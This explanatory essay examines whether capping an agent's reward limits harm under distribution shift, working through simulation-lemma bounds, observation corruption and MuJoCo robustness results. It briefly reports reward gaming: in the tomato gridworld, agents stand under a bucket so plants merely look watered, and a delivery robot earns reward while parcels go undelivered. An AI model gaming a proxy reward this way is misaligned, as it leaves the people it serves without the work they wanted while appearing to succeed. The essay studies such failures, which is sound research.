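# Does bounding an agent's reward limit the harm it causes under distribution shift?

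## Rewards, values and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use this method to train game players, robots and language models. An agent learns in one set of situations and then has to act in others. For example, a robot may move from a simulator to a factory floor, or dirt may collect on its camera lens. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and it can make an agent that did well in training perform badly.

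Several theorems limit how much reward an agent can lose under distribution shift. If the reward at each step must be between 0 and 1, no change in the world can reduce the agent's reward by more than 1 per step. The theorems also tie the loss to the size of the shift, so a small enough shift causes little loss. A proposal to limit the harm an agent does in unfamiliar conditions by keeping its rewards within narrow limits needs a further argument, because the theorems cap only lost reward. For example, if the lowest possible reward is 0, a collision that dents a door and a collision that brings down a building can both score 0.

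### The basic quantities

*Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lays out the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process, in its opening chapter. At each step, the world is in some state s, and the agent chooses an action a using its policy π, which gives each action a probability in each state. The agent receives the reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). That probability depends only on the current state and action.

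Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value of any policy in any world is at least 0 and at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which it reaches when every reward is 1. This maximum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A distribution shift can therefore lower the value of an agent's policy by at most 100 when γ = 0.99.

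For any bounded reward, values lie in an interval whose width is the reward range (the largest possible one-step reward minus the smallest) times the effective horizon. Under most policies, state values span only part of that interval. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the value function range, which is the highest state value minus the lowest under a given policy.

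### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can affect a delivery robot trained indoors on dry floors in three ways. First, the world can respond differently to the robot's actions. On an icy pavement its wheels slip, so the same action in the same state has a different result. Second, the robot can see the world wrongly. If its lens is smeared, the floor behaves as before, but the robot picks its action for a state it is not in. Third, the reward can stop measuring what people want. Suppose the robot earns its reward whenever a customer's phone logs a delivery, and in a new building phones log one as soon as the robot enters the lobby. Even with good grip and a clean lens, the robot keeps earning rewards while the parcels pile up downstairs.

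Ying and colleagues formalize the ice and lens examples. In the ice example, new transition probabilities replace P and everything else stays the same. In the lens example, a function ν maps the true state s to an apparent state ν(s), and the agent acts as its policy prescribes for ν(s). Their set-up assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't cover the lobby example.

A finer division comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They break one step of interaction into five parts, any of which can change:

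- the state in which an episode starts
- the way a state produces an observation
- the way hardware and software carry out the policy (lower numerical precision can alter the actions, for example)
- the transition probabilities
- the rule that generates the reward

They mainly warn that robustness to one change is no evidence of robustness to another. No single method did best under every kind of change across the published benchmarks and their own grid experiments, and none of the studies they mapped tested a changed observation mechanism or a changed implementation of the policy. The five parts also do not include what people want. In the lobby, the rule is unchanged and still gives a reward of 1 when the phone logs a delivery, but the robot has reached places where the rule no longer matches what people want. Even a complete list of changes to the interaction can therefore leave out this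 failure.

### Robustness problems and specification problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes robustness problems from specification problems. It presents small worlds on grids of at most ten cells by ten, each with two scoring rules. The agent receives a reward function, while a performance function hidden from the agent scores what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call the difficulty a robustness problem when the two functions are identical and a specification problem when they differ. In more general terms, the reward the agent receives is the proxy reward, and the measure of what designers or users want is the true utility.

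Their test of distribution shift is the lava world, a robustness problem. The agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per time step in episodes of at most 100 steps. After a million training steps, the experimenters moved the bridge by one cell. Two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points per episode. In some runs the agent headed straight for the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The experimenters had rescaled A2C's training rewards to lie between −1 and 1, and it still failed. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's agents would handle a moved bridge. But they do illustrate that a narrow reward range can limit the possible score without helping the agent find the bridge.

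The tomato world is a specification problem. The agent should water plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, but its reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent stands under a bucket, it sees every plant as watered, and both algorithms learned to stand there. The reward is bounded by the number of plants, and the agent under the bucket collects the maximum while the plants dry out.

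In a robustness problem, the safety proposal's limit on lost reward also limits lost performance, because reward and performance are the same number. In the tomato world, the agent can perform badly without losing any reward, so a theorem that limits lost reward does not limit lost performance.

Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should prioritise specification problems. An agent has an incentive to become more robust because robustness earns it more reward, but it has no incentive to repair a faulty reward function. This seems right, but an incentive helps only an agent that can still learn. The lava-world agents had a strong incentive to find the moved bridge, but they had never encountered a moved bridge in training.

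### The range inequality

To connect the size of a shift to the size of a loss, one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The total variation distance between P and Q is half the summed absolute difference of their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

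Now let f be any quantity that always lies between a and b, such as a reward. The inequality on which the bounds rest is

|mean of f under P − mean of f under Q| ≤ (b − a) × TV(P, Q)

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that uses the midpoint of the interval, m = (a + b)/2. The difference between the two means is Σ f(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so Σ m(P(x) − Q(x)) is zero, and the difference also equals Σ (f(x) − m)(P(x) − Q(x)). Every value of f lies within (b − a)/2 of m, so the difference is at most (b − a)/2 times Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. This bound equals (b − a) times the total variation distance.

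Some texts have a factor of 2 instead. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) assumes that f never exceeds M in absolute value, and bounds the difference of means by 2M times the total variation distance. If f runs from −M to M, this is the same result, since the range is 2M. If f lies between 100 and 101, the bound is far weaker, because the factor is 202 and the range is only 1. The range is the right measure because adding a constant to every outcome cannot change a difference of means.

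Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers its parcel and 0 if it fails. It delivers 90% of the time in training and 60% after the shift. The total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 and the range is 1, so the inequality allows the mean score to fall by at most 0.3. It falls by exactly that much, from 0.9 to 0.6. *Partially ordered models* (2010) notes that the inequality is always exact when there are only two outcomes. If a failure scores −9 instead of 0, the robot still fails 40% of the time after the shift, but the range becomes 10 and the mean falls from 0 to −3, again the full amount allowed.

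With more outcomes, the true loss can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a late delivery scores 0.9 and the shift makes 30% of all deliveries late instead of punctual, without causing any new failures. The total variation distance is still 0.3, but the mean falls only from 0.9 to 0.87. The bound is larger because it covers the worst case, in which all the probability that moves goes from the best outcome to the worst.

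The bound also depends on which distributions one compares. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent with an accurate camera that begins 70% of its episodes on the left and 30% on the right. The shift swaps these shares and mirrors the camera image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time before and after, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations is 0. For pairs of true side and observed side, the distance is 1, because every pair that occurred before has become impossible. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for naming its side correctly, its mean score drops from 1 to 0. A monitor that watched only the camera feed would have detected no shift before the agent moved. When the distance is 1, the inequality gives a vacuous bound, meaning one no smaller than the largest possible loss.

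So far f has been the reward of a single step. If f is instead the value of the next state, the inequality covers the effect of one changed transition on all later rewards. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) uses the inequality as part of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model of the world cause errors in value. The bounds of Ying and colleagues for changed transitions also multiply a total variation distance by the range of the value function.

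### Four things that "bounded" can mean

Discussions of bounded objectives often conflate properties that an agent can have separately. The weakest is a bounded reward at each step. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every minute it stays in operation has a bounded reward per step, but without discounting its total reward has no limit, because each extra minute adds as much as the last. A discount factor below 1, or a fixed end to the episode, bounds the total as well.

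A task can bound the total reward without anyone cutting off or flattening the reward. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent must find its way to a goal and receives a reward of 0 until it arrives and 1 on arrival. If the policy needs d steps, its value is γᵈ, which never exceeds 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value is about 0.90 for a goal ten steps away and 0.37 for one a hundred steps away.

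Designers can bound the training signal by clipping it or saturating it. Clipping cuts the reward off at fixed limits. With limits of −1 and 1, the agent learns from raw scores of 3 and 300 as if both were 1. Saturating passes the reward through a smooth curve that levels off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a saturating reward to train language models on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. They subtract the score of a reference answer and apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to the difference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, but no answer can reach 1.

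Flattening the grade for a single answer with a sigmoid does not make the trained model easy to satisfy. An agent that pursued the sum of these grades over all its conversations would gain as much from the millionth good answer as from the first, so it would always have a reason to seek more conversations. The trained model also may not pursue the grades at all, since they are a tool for adjusting it.

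The remaining property, satiable utility, concerns what an agent wants from the world. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it, and it is satiable if modest resources bring it close to its maximum. Suppose an agent with w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−w/10,000). At $50,000 it has 0.993 of the maximum, and any amount of further wealth adds less than 0.007. The utility function w/(w + 10¹²) has the same ceiling of 1, but an agent with that utility and a million dollars has only about a millionth of the maximum, so more wealth could still add nearly all of the possible utility.

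## How much value is lost when the world changes

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it moves along its route and 0 for each step it is stalled. In training it never stalls, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 its value on the route is 100. Then someone waxes the corridor floor, and the robot now has a 1% chance of stalling at every step on the route. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions over next states is 0.01. Rewards still range from 0 to 1, but the robot loses about half of its value if a stall is permanent and less than 5 of the 100 if it is back on its route after five steps.

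### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma compares a fixed policy's values in two worlds that have the same rewards, between 0 and 1, but different transition probabilities. Let P and V be the transition probabilities and the policy's value function in training, and let P̂ and V̂ be their counterparts after the shift. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between P and P̂ over all states and actions, and let D be the largest gap between V(s) and V̂(s) over all states s.

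The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the mean value of the next state. The reward now is the same in both worlds and cancels, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × (mean of V under P − mean of V̂ under P̂)

Adding and subtracting the mean of V under P̂ splits the right-hand side in two:

γ × (mean of V under P − mean of V under P̂) + γ × (mean of V − V̂ under P̂)

The first bracket compares the same function under two distributions, so by the range inequality it is at most δ times the range of V. That range is at most 1/(1−γ). The second bracket is an average of gaps, none of which exceeds D. Hence D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

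D ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single bad transition can eliminate all future reward, and the other because a bad transition can happen at every step. For the robot, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99, out of a value of 100.

The same calculation also has an exact form, which Jamieson gives in a 2026 University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning:

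Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Here Q is the value of taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards. The term (P − P̂)V is the value lost in one changed transition, and the inverse matrix adds up these losses over the policy's discounted visits in the changed world. A changed transition therefore loses no value if the policy never reaches it, or if the states it leads to have as much value as the old ones.

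Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to know how accurate an agent's learned model of the world must be before the agent can rely on plans made with it. Their version requires every transition probability and every mean reward in the model to be within α of the truth. The values then agree to within ε if α is of the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return over those steps. Halving the error in value therefore requires probabilities four times as accurate, whereas in the form derived above it only requires halving δ.

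That linear form is now the usual one. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) states it with an upper limit on the reward, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) relies on it too. Both also allow the reward to change, and if it changes by at most ε in any state, the bound grows by ε/(1−γ). A robot that earned 0.99 per step instead of 1 would lose exactly that amount, which is 1 out of 100. If it instead had a 1% chance per step of stalling permanently, it would lose about fifty times as much.

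### When the robot can recover

The derivation replaced the range of V with the largest size it could have. Theorem 1 of Ying and colleagues keeps the actual range, the value function range. If J and Ĵ are the policy's expected values from the start in the two worlds, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γ/(1−γ) × δ × (highest V − lowest V)

The printed theorem has 2γ where this formula has γ. The 2 is unnecessary, and the proof in the paper's appendix ends without it. The probability differences sum to zero, so the midpoint argument behind the range inequality also applies to the values of the next states and gives δ times the range.

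If stalls are permanent, a stalled robot has a value of 0 and a moving one has a value of 100, so the value function range is 100 and the bound is again 99. If stalls last five steps, a robot that has just stalled earns nothing for five steps and then has a value of 100, so its value when it stalls is 0.99⁵ × 100, or about 95.1. The range is about 4.9, and the bound is 99 × 0.01 × 4.9, also about 4.9. The true loss is 4.6. If stalls last 100 steps because a technician has to fetch the robot, the range and the bound are both 63 and the true loss is 39.

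A restart routine cuts the bound by a factor of twenty without changing the rewards. Ying and colleagues point out that the value function range depends on the policy, so designers can reduce it through training, even though they cannot choose how far the world will shift.

The theorem takes the range over every state, including states that the shift never leads to. If the building has an open stairwell from which the robot cannot return, the range is 100 and the bound is 99, even if every new stall lasts only five steps. Jamieson's identity allows a finer calculation because it uses only the values of possible next states.

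The problem is more serious if the shift also damages recovery, because the value function range describes recovery only in the training world. Suppose the wax also prevents a stalled robot from restarting. The transition out of the stall then changes completely, so δ is 1 and the bound is 485, which is still correct but useless. The robot loses 49.7 rather than 4.6. An engineer who tested the restart routine only on dry floors would have measured a value function range of 4.9 and had no warning of the larger loss.

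A bad policy can also have a small range. A robot that stays parked earns 0 from every state, so its range is 0 and it loses nothing under any shift. Ying and colleagues give this explanation for why two low-scoring algorithms in their experiments were robust.

Without discounting, recovery matters even more. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) studies problems in which the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. A policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost, however small the cost of each step. The paper's version of the simulation lemma therefore assumes that each world has at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal. It also assumes a positive minimum cost per step, and the error bound grows as that minimum shrinks.

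### The tightest possible bound

For permanent stalls, the linear bound of 99 is about twice the true loss. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to how the usual proof adds up errors. That proof allows the change in the world to misplace another δ of the probability at every step, for a total of tδ after t steps. With δ = 0.01, the total is 100% of the probability after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200.

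Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Both worlds start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, because the transition probabilities from any state overlap by at least that much. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. It shrinks towards zero but never goes below it, so the corresponding upper bound on the misplaced probability never exceeds 1.

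With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss at step t is at most the misplaced probability, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ))

Replacing 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ with tδ in the same sum gives the linear bound exactly. The two results nearly agree when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ.

Lobel and Parr define the error ε_T as the summed absolute difference of the probabilities, without the factor of ½, so it is twice the total variation distance, and their formulas contain ε_T/2 where this section has δ. For example, a 1% chance of stalling gives ε_T = 0.02. Luo and colleagues also use the summed difference, which is why their version has a 2 in the denominator.

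To prove that no smaller bound can hold for all worlds, Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds for which the loss equals the bound. The first world has two states, with rewards 1 and 0, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. In the second, the agent slips from the good state to the bad one with probability ε_T/2 per step and never returns. This is the robot with permanent stalls. Its value after the shift is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3, and its loss is about 49.7, equal to the bound. The shift has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801, because discounting works like a constant chance that all reward ends at the next step.

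| Added chance of stalling per step, δ | Linear bound | Tight bound, and true loss if stalls are permanent | Value function range bound, five-step stalls | True loss, five-step stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 495 (vacuous) | 83.2 | 24.3 | 19.5 |

The linear bound becomes vacuous when δ reaches (1−γ)/γ, which is just over 1% for γ = 0.99 and about 0.1% for γ = 0.999. The longer the horizon, the more an agent can lose and the smaller the shifts the linear bound covers. With five-step stalls, the bound based on the value function's range stays below 100 until δ is about 0.21.

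For a fixed policy, the tight bound is vacuous only if δ is 1. It is tight because some pair of worlds reaches it, but most pairs lose less. The bound does not account for recovery, so for five-step stalls it still gives 49.7, ten times the true loss.

Once a bound on the loss becomes vacuous, only the cap set by the reward range remains. *Ask to Learn* (2026) includes a theorem with this structure, about learning with an imperfect simulator. The loss is at most the smaller of two quantities: a sum of terms that grow with the simulator's error, and H, the largest value possible in an episode. If the algorithm stops in its first round, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most H. A bounded reward always provides such a cap, but the agent can still lose all the value available in the episode.

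Lobel and Parr also give a tight bound for fixed-length episodes without discounting. For 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the linear bound is 49.5 and the tight bound is 36.6.

### Comparing the best policies

So far the policy has stayed the same while the world changed. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator usually want to know something else, namely how much worse it does in the real world than the best policy for the real world would do. Call the policy that is best in the simulator A and the one that is best in reality B. Lobel and Parr split the shortfall into three differences:

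(B in reality − B in the simulator) + (B in the simulator − A in the simulator) + (A in the simulator − A in reality)

The middle difference is zero or negative because A is the best policy in the simulator. The other two differences each compare one policy in two worlds, so the simulation lemma bounds each of them, and the shortfall is at most twice the fixed-policy bound. For γ = 0.99, this doubled tight bound is 18 when δ is 0.001 and 99.5 when δ is 0.01. It becomes vacuous at the same δ as the ordinary linear bound.

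The shortfall can exceed the fixed-policy bound. Suppose a robot can deliver through a courtyard for a reward of 1 per step or through a corridor for 0.503 per step. In the simulator, the courtyard has a 1% chance per step of a permanent stall and the corridor has none. In reality, the corridor has that risk and the courtyard has none. The simulated values are 50.25 for the courtyard and 50.3 for the corridor, so training picks the corridor. In reality, the corridor is worth 25.3 and the courtyard 100. The robot falls 74.7 short of the best policy, although the value of its own policy drops by only 25. The shortfall is larger than the drop because the simulator underestimated the courtyard as well as overestimating the corridor, and the two errors add up.

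Training also tends to lead policies to errors of the first sort. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. They also warn against judging a simulator by whether its best achievable value matches the real world's, since two worlds can share that value and have no good policies in common. They instead train the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. In their control experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that matter for the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

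An agent can also fall far behind the best policy without any drop in the reward it receives. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives an example with two actions. The simulator correctly rates the first action higher at the start, by, say, 0.1. Each time the agent takes the first action, its reward stays the same, but the reward for the second rises by, say, 0.001. After 100 steps the second action has caught up, but the agent has no data on it and keeps choosing the first. A thousand steps later, the agent's total reward is about 250 below that of the best fixed plan. Two thousand steps later it is about 1,000 below, because the shortfall grows with the square of the time since the second action caught up. Refitting the simulator to the agent's experience does not help, since that experience includes no data on the second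 action.

Parikh and colleagues then simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days to test when trying other actions raises value. When unsold stock stayed saleable for several days, ordering too much cost little. The simulator's policy already stocked the machines almost fully, so a shift in demand left little to gain, and no strategy beat that policy by more than about 3%. When stock spoiled after a day, mistakes were expensive. If, in addition, a widespread shift did not show up in the machines' own sales, limited experiments raised value by a median of 72%, compared with 51% for refitting to sales data alone. The simulation lemma leaves out the value lost by experimenting. When nothing had changed, that loss was about 2% for the limited experiments and between 16% and 96% for two strategies that explored without a budget.

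### How large is δ in practice?

All of these bounds depend on δ, the largest error over every state and action. Luo and colleagues note that this is hard to measure, because training data come from the states that an earlier policy visited. They give a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on such data. It measures the error by the KL divergence, which is how far one distribution is from another, in nats, and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Engineers can estimate these quantities, but the bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, it becomes vacuous once the average divergence passes about 0.00005 nats, even if the two policies are identical. According to Luo and colleagues, some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors grow with the horizon. With δ = 0.01, at least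 90% of the overlap remains after ten steps.

*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two situations. If engineers build a model by counting real transitions, they can use statistics to determine, with high probability, how large its error is. If they use an inaccurate simulator, the error may be unknown.

More data does not always remove the penalty for simulator error either. In domain randomization, engineers train a policy on many variants of a simulator, such as ones with different friction or masses, in the hope that reality resembles one of them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) shows that the penalty vanishes with enough data if the real world is among the variants and the data can identify it. Otherwise the penalty levels off at the error of the best variant. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues build uncertainty about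 the simulator into separate safety constraints instead of relying on total reward. They report that the method kept two kinds of real robot within those constraints.

Total variation distance can also exaggerate a shift. Suppose that at every step the real robot ends up one millimetre from where the simulator places it. The two outcomes never coincide, so δ is 1 and every bound above is vacuous, although the robot may deliver its parcels just as well. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for such cases that uses distances and does not depend on the reward range. It assumes that the reward, the robot's choice of action and the world's response all change smoothly with position. Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, including the effect of the changed action, and each step shrinks a small gap between the real and simulated positions by a tenth. Then a one-millimetre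 error per step lowers the value by at most 0.9 out of 100. When γ = 0.99, the bound holds only if such gaps grow by less than about 1% per step. A robot driving along the edge of a staircase does not meet this condition, because a difference of one millimetre can determine whether it falls.

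## How much value is lost when the agent sees wrongly

Suppose the corridor floor is dry again, but dirt has built up on the delivery robot's lens. The robot acts on an apparent state ν(s), while what happens next still depends on the true state s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model the worst case as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary chooses ν to do as much damage as possible, but ν(s) must come from a set of allowed substitutes for s, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. A guarantee against the worst choice also covers accidental errors of the same size.

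### A bound for corrupted observations

An agent with corrupted observations behaves like an agent that sees correctly and follows a different policy. The derivation is therefore close to that of the simulation lemma. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all allowed substitutes ŝ. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following π with correct observations. If V̂ is the value with corrupted observations, then

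V(s) − V̂(s) = (mean of Q under π(·|s) − mean of Q under π(·|ν(s))) + γ × (mean of V − V̂ at the next state)

Suppose all rewards lie between −R and R. Then Q lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so by the range inequality the first bracket is at most 2Rε/(1−γ). If D is the largest gap between V and V̂, the last term is at most γD. Solving for D gives

D ≤ 2Rε / (1−γ)²

Zhang and colleagues start from a general inequality for comparing two policies and arrive at nearly the same result:

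D ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × R × ε

For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, their constant is 19,802, while the derivation above gives 20,000. The printed formula counts the loss of immediate reward only once, although that loss can occur at every step. Ying and colleagues include the missing factor when they compare this bound with their own.

The printed constant is slightly too small, though the error is too small to matter in practice. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, then earns −1 on that step and every step after. If corruption raises the chance of the wrong action from 0 to 0.005% per step, the agent loses 0.995, but the theorem as printed limits the loss to 0.990.

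The size of the constant matters more. With rewards between −1 and 1, no agent can lose more than 200, so the bound is vacuous once the action probabilities shift by about 1%. The overlap argument behind Lobel and Parr's tight bound also applies here and gives a bound of 2Rε / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε))). For a 1% shift this equals 100.5, which is exactly what the agent in the example loses. Even the best possible bound of this kind therefore allows the agent to lose about half of the maximum at a 1% shift.

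### What recovery changes

Theorem 2 of Ying and colleagues splits Q into the reward now and the value of the next state. For the second part it uses the value function range:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γ/(1−γ) × ε × (highest V − lowest V) + 2/(1−γ) × ε × (largest absolute reward)

When the robot's stalls last five steps, its value function has a range of 4.9. With a largest reward of 1 and a 1% shift, the first term is about 4.9 and the second is 2. The theorem therefore limits the loss to about 6.9, compared with 198 under the bound of Zhang and colleagues.

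The second term has no counterpart in the bound for changed floors, because a robot on a slippery floor still picks the right action and collects its reward for that step. A robot that misreads its surroundings can pick an action that earns less immediately, so the bound stays at 2 even if all states have the same value. The midpoint argument also improves this term by replacing twice the largest absolute reward with the reward range. For rewards between 0 and 1, the term is then 1 and the whole bound is 5.9. If the robot takes a wrong turn, loses that step's reward and then stalls for five steps, its true loss is 5.6.

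As before, a single trap removes the improvement. If the building has an open stairwell, Theorem 2 bounds the loss at 101, which is more than the robot can lose.

### When the distance is 0 or 1

These figures assume that corruption shifts the action probabilities by 1%, but many trained agents do not randomize. A deep Q-network, for example, always takes the action it scores highest. The distance is therefore 1 if corruption changes which action scores highest, and 0 otherwise. When the distance is 1, Theorem 2 gives an upper bound of 685 on the robot's loss, although the robot has only 100 to lose.

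Continuous actions make this worse. As with the one-millimetre simulator error, changing an exact steering angle by a thousandth of a degree already gives a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore add normally distributed noise to the action. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose means are d apart, the distance is

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove this form. The approximation that Zhang and colleagues print for small d is twice as large, because their proof omits the factor of ½ in the total variation distance. If dirt on the lens changes the steering angle by 1° and the noise has a standard deviation of 10°, the distance is 0.04. To bring it down to 1%,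 the noise would need a standard deviation of 40°, and a robot that steers so erratically would not get far down a corridor.

A single state can also determine ε. Suppose the dirt changes the robot's action only in a basement the robot never enters. The largest distance is then 1 and the bounds are vacuous, although the robot loses no value. The proof of Theorem 2 begins with an exact identity that, like Jamieson's, weights each state by how often the agent visits it. If the dirt completely changes the robot's action on 1% of its visits, with later visits discounted, the average distance is 0.01 and the bound is again 6.9.

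The theorem uses the maximum because engineers rarely know where a corrupted agent will go. But they can record where the agent goes when its lens is clean, feed the policy a corrupted copy of each observation, and check how often its choice would have changed. Zhang and colleagues' starting inequality can use an average over these clean visits. However, it multiplies that average by the full 1/(1−γ)², so an average distance of 1% already makes the bound vacuous.

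A policy can also avoid all loss from corruption by ignoring what it sees. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns 0. The best policy has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. An adversary that can show the agent any of the three states can make that policy choose wrongly every time, reducing its value to 0. An agent that flips a coin has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. An agent that always takes the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. No policy is best from every starting state, so designers have to decide which states matter more.

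### Agents with little to lose

Ying and colleagues found low degradation alongside poor performance in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. They trained agents on five tasks with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination. Their own algorithm, CPPO, extends PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. CPPO adds a requirement that the average return of the worst episodes stay above a threshold, which it adjusts as the agent improves.

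This requirement substitutes for limiting the range of the value function directly. Ying and colleagues note that the value of the worst state is hard to estimate, and that focusing on it can make a policy too cautious. The substitute is only approximate, because the worst episodes from the usual starting points do not necessarily pass through the worst state.

With no disturbance, the trained agents had these returns (mean ± standard deviation):

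| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPG | 12.8 ± 0.0 | 897 ± 531 | 629 ± 229 | 48 ± 11 | 888 ± 210 |
| PG-CMDP | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 929 ± 563 | 597 ± 220 | 55 ± 19 | 1,039 ± 21 |
| TRPO | 1,625 ± 356 | 2,074 ± 741 | 2,006 ± 399 | 101 ± 29 | 2,391 ± 455 |
| PPO | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,245 ± 947 | 2,946 ± 944 | 122 ± 8 | 2,726 ± 886 |
| CPPO | 3,515 ± 247 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 3,194 ± 648 | 183 ± 46 | 3,145 ± 158 |

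The experimenters then tested the agents under conditions that were not part of their training. They made the bodies heavier or lighter in HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer and Hopper, and in separate tests added Gaussian noise to the observations. Returns fell further as the change in mass or the noise grew, as the theorems would suggest. CPPO kept higher returns than the other algorithms, most clearly in Swimmer and Hopper. It also did better when the experimenters replaced the random noise with small changes designed to mislead the policy.

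These results are only modest evidence that controlling the worst episodes makes an agent robust. CPPO already had the highest mean return on every task before any disturbance, so part of its lead under disturbance may come from a policy that was better to begin with. Its initial lead over PPO is clear only in Swimmer, where it is about four standard errors. On the other four tasks it is less than 1.5 standard errors.

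The performance of VPG and PG-CMDP changed little under both kinds of disturbance, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the small range of their value functions. On Ant, a PPO agent that lost 90% of its return would still collect 26 times as much as the undisturbed VPG agent. An engineer who chose the agent with the smallest drop would nevertheless choose VPG, so robustness tests need to report the return under disturbance as well as the drop.

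### Smoother policies

The bounds shrink if a policy responds less to small changes in what it sees, and designers can train for this without changing the reward. Zhang and colleagues add a training penalty for the largest change in the agent's action that any allowed corruption of its observations could cause. For randomized policies, they measure this change by the KL divergence, because the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.0002 nats thus guarantees a distance of at most 1%.

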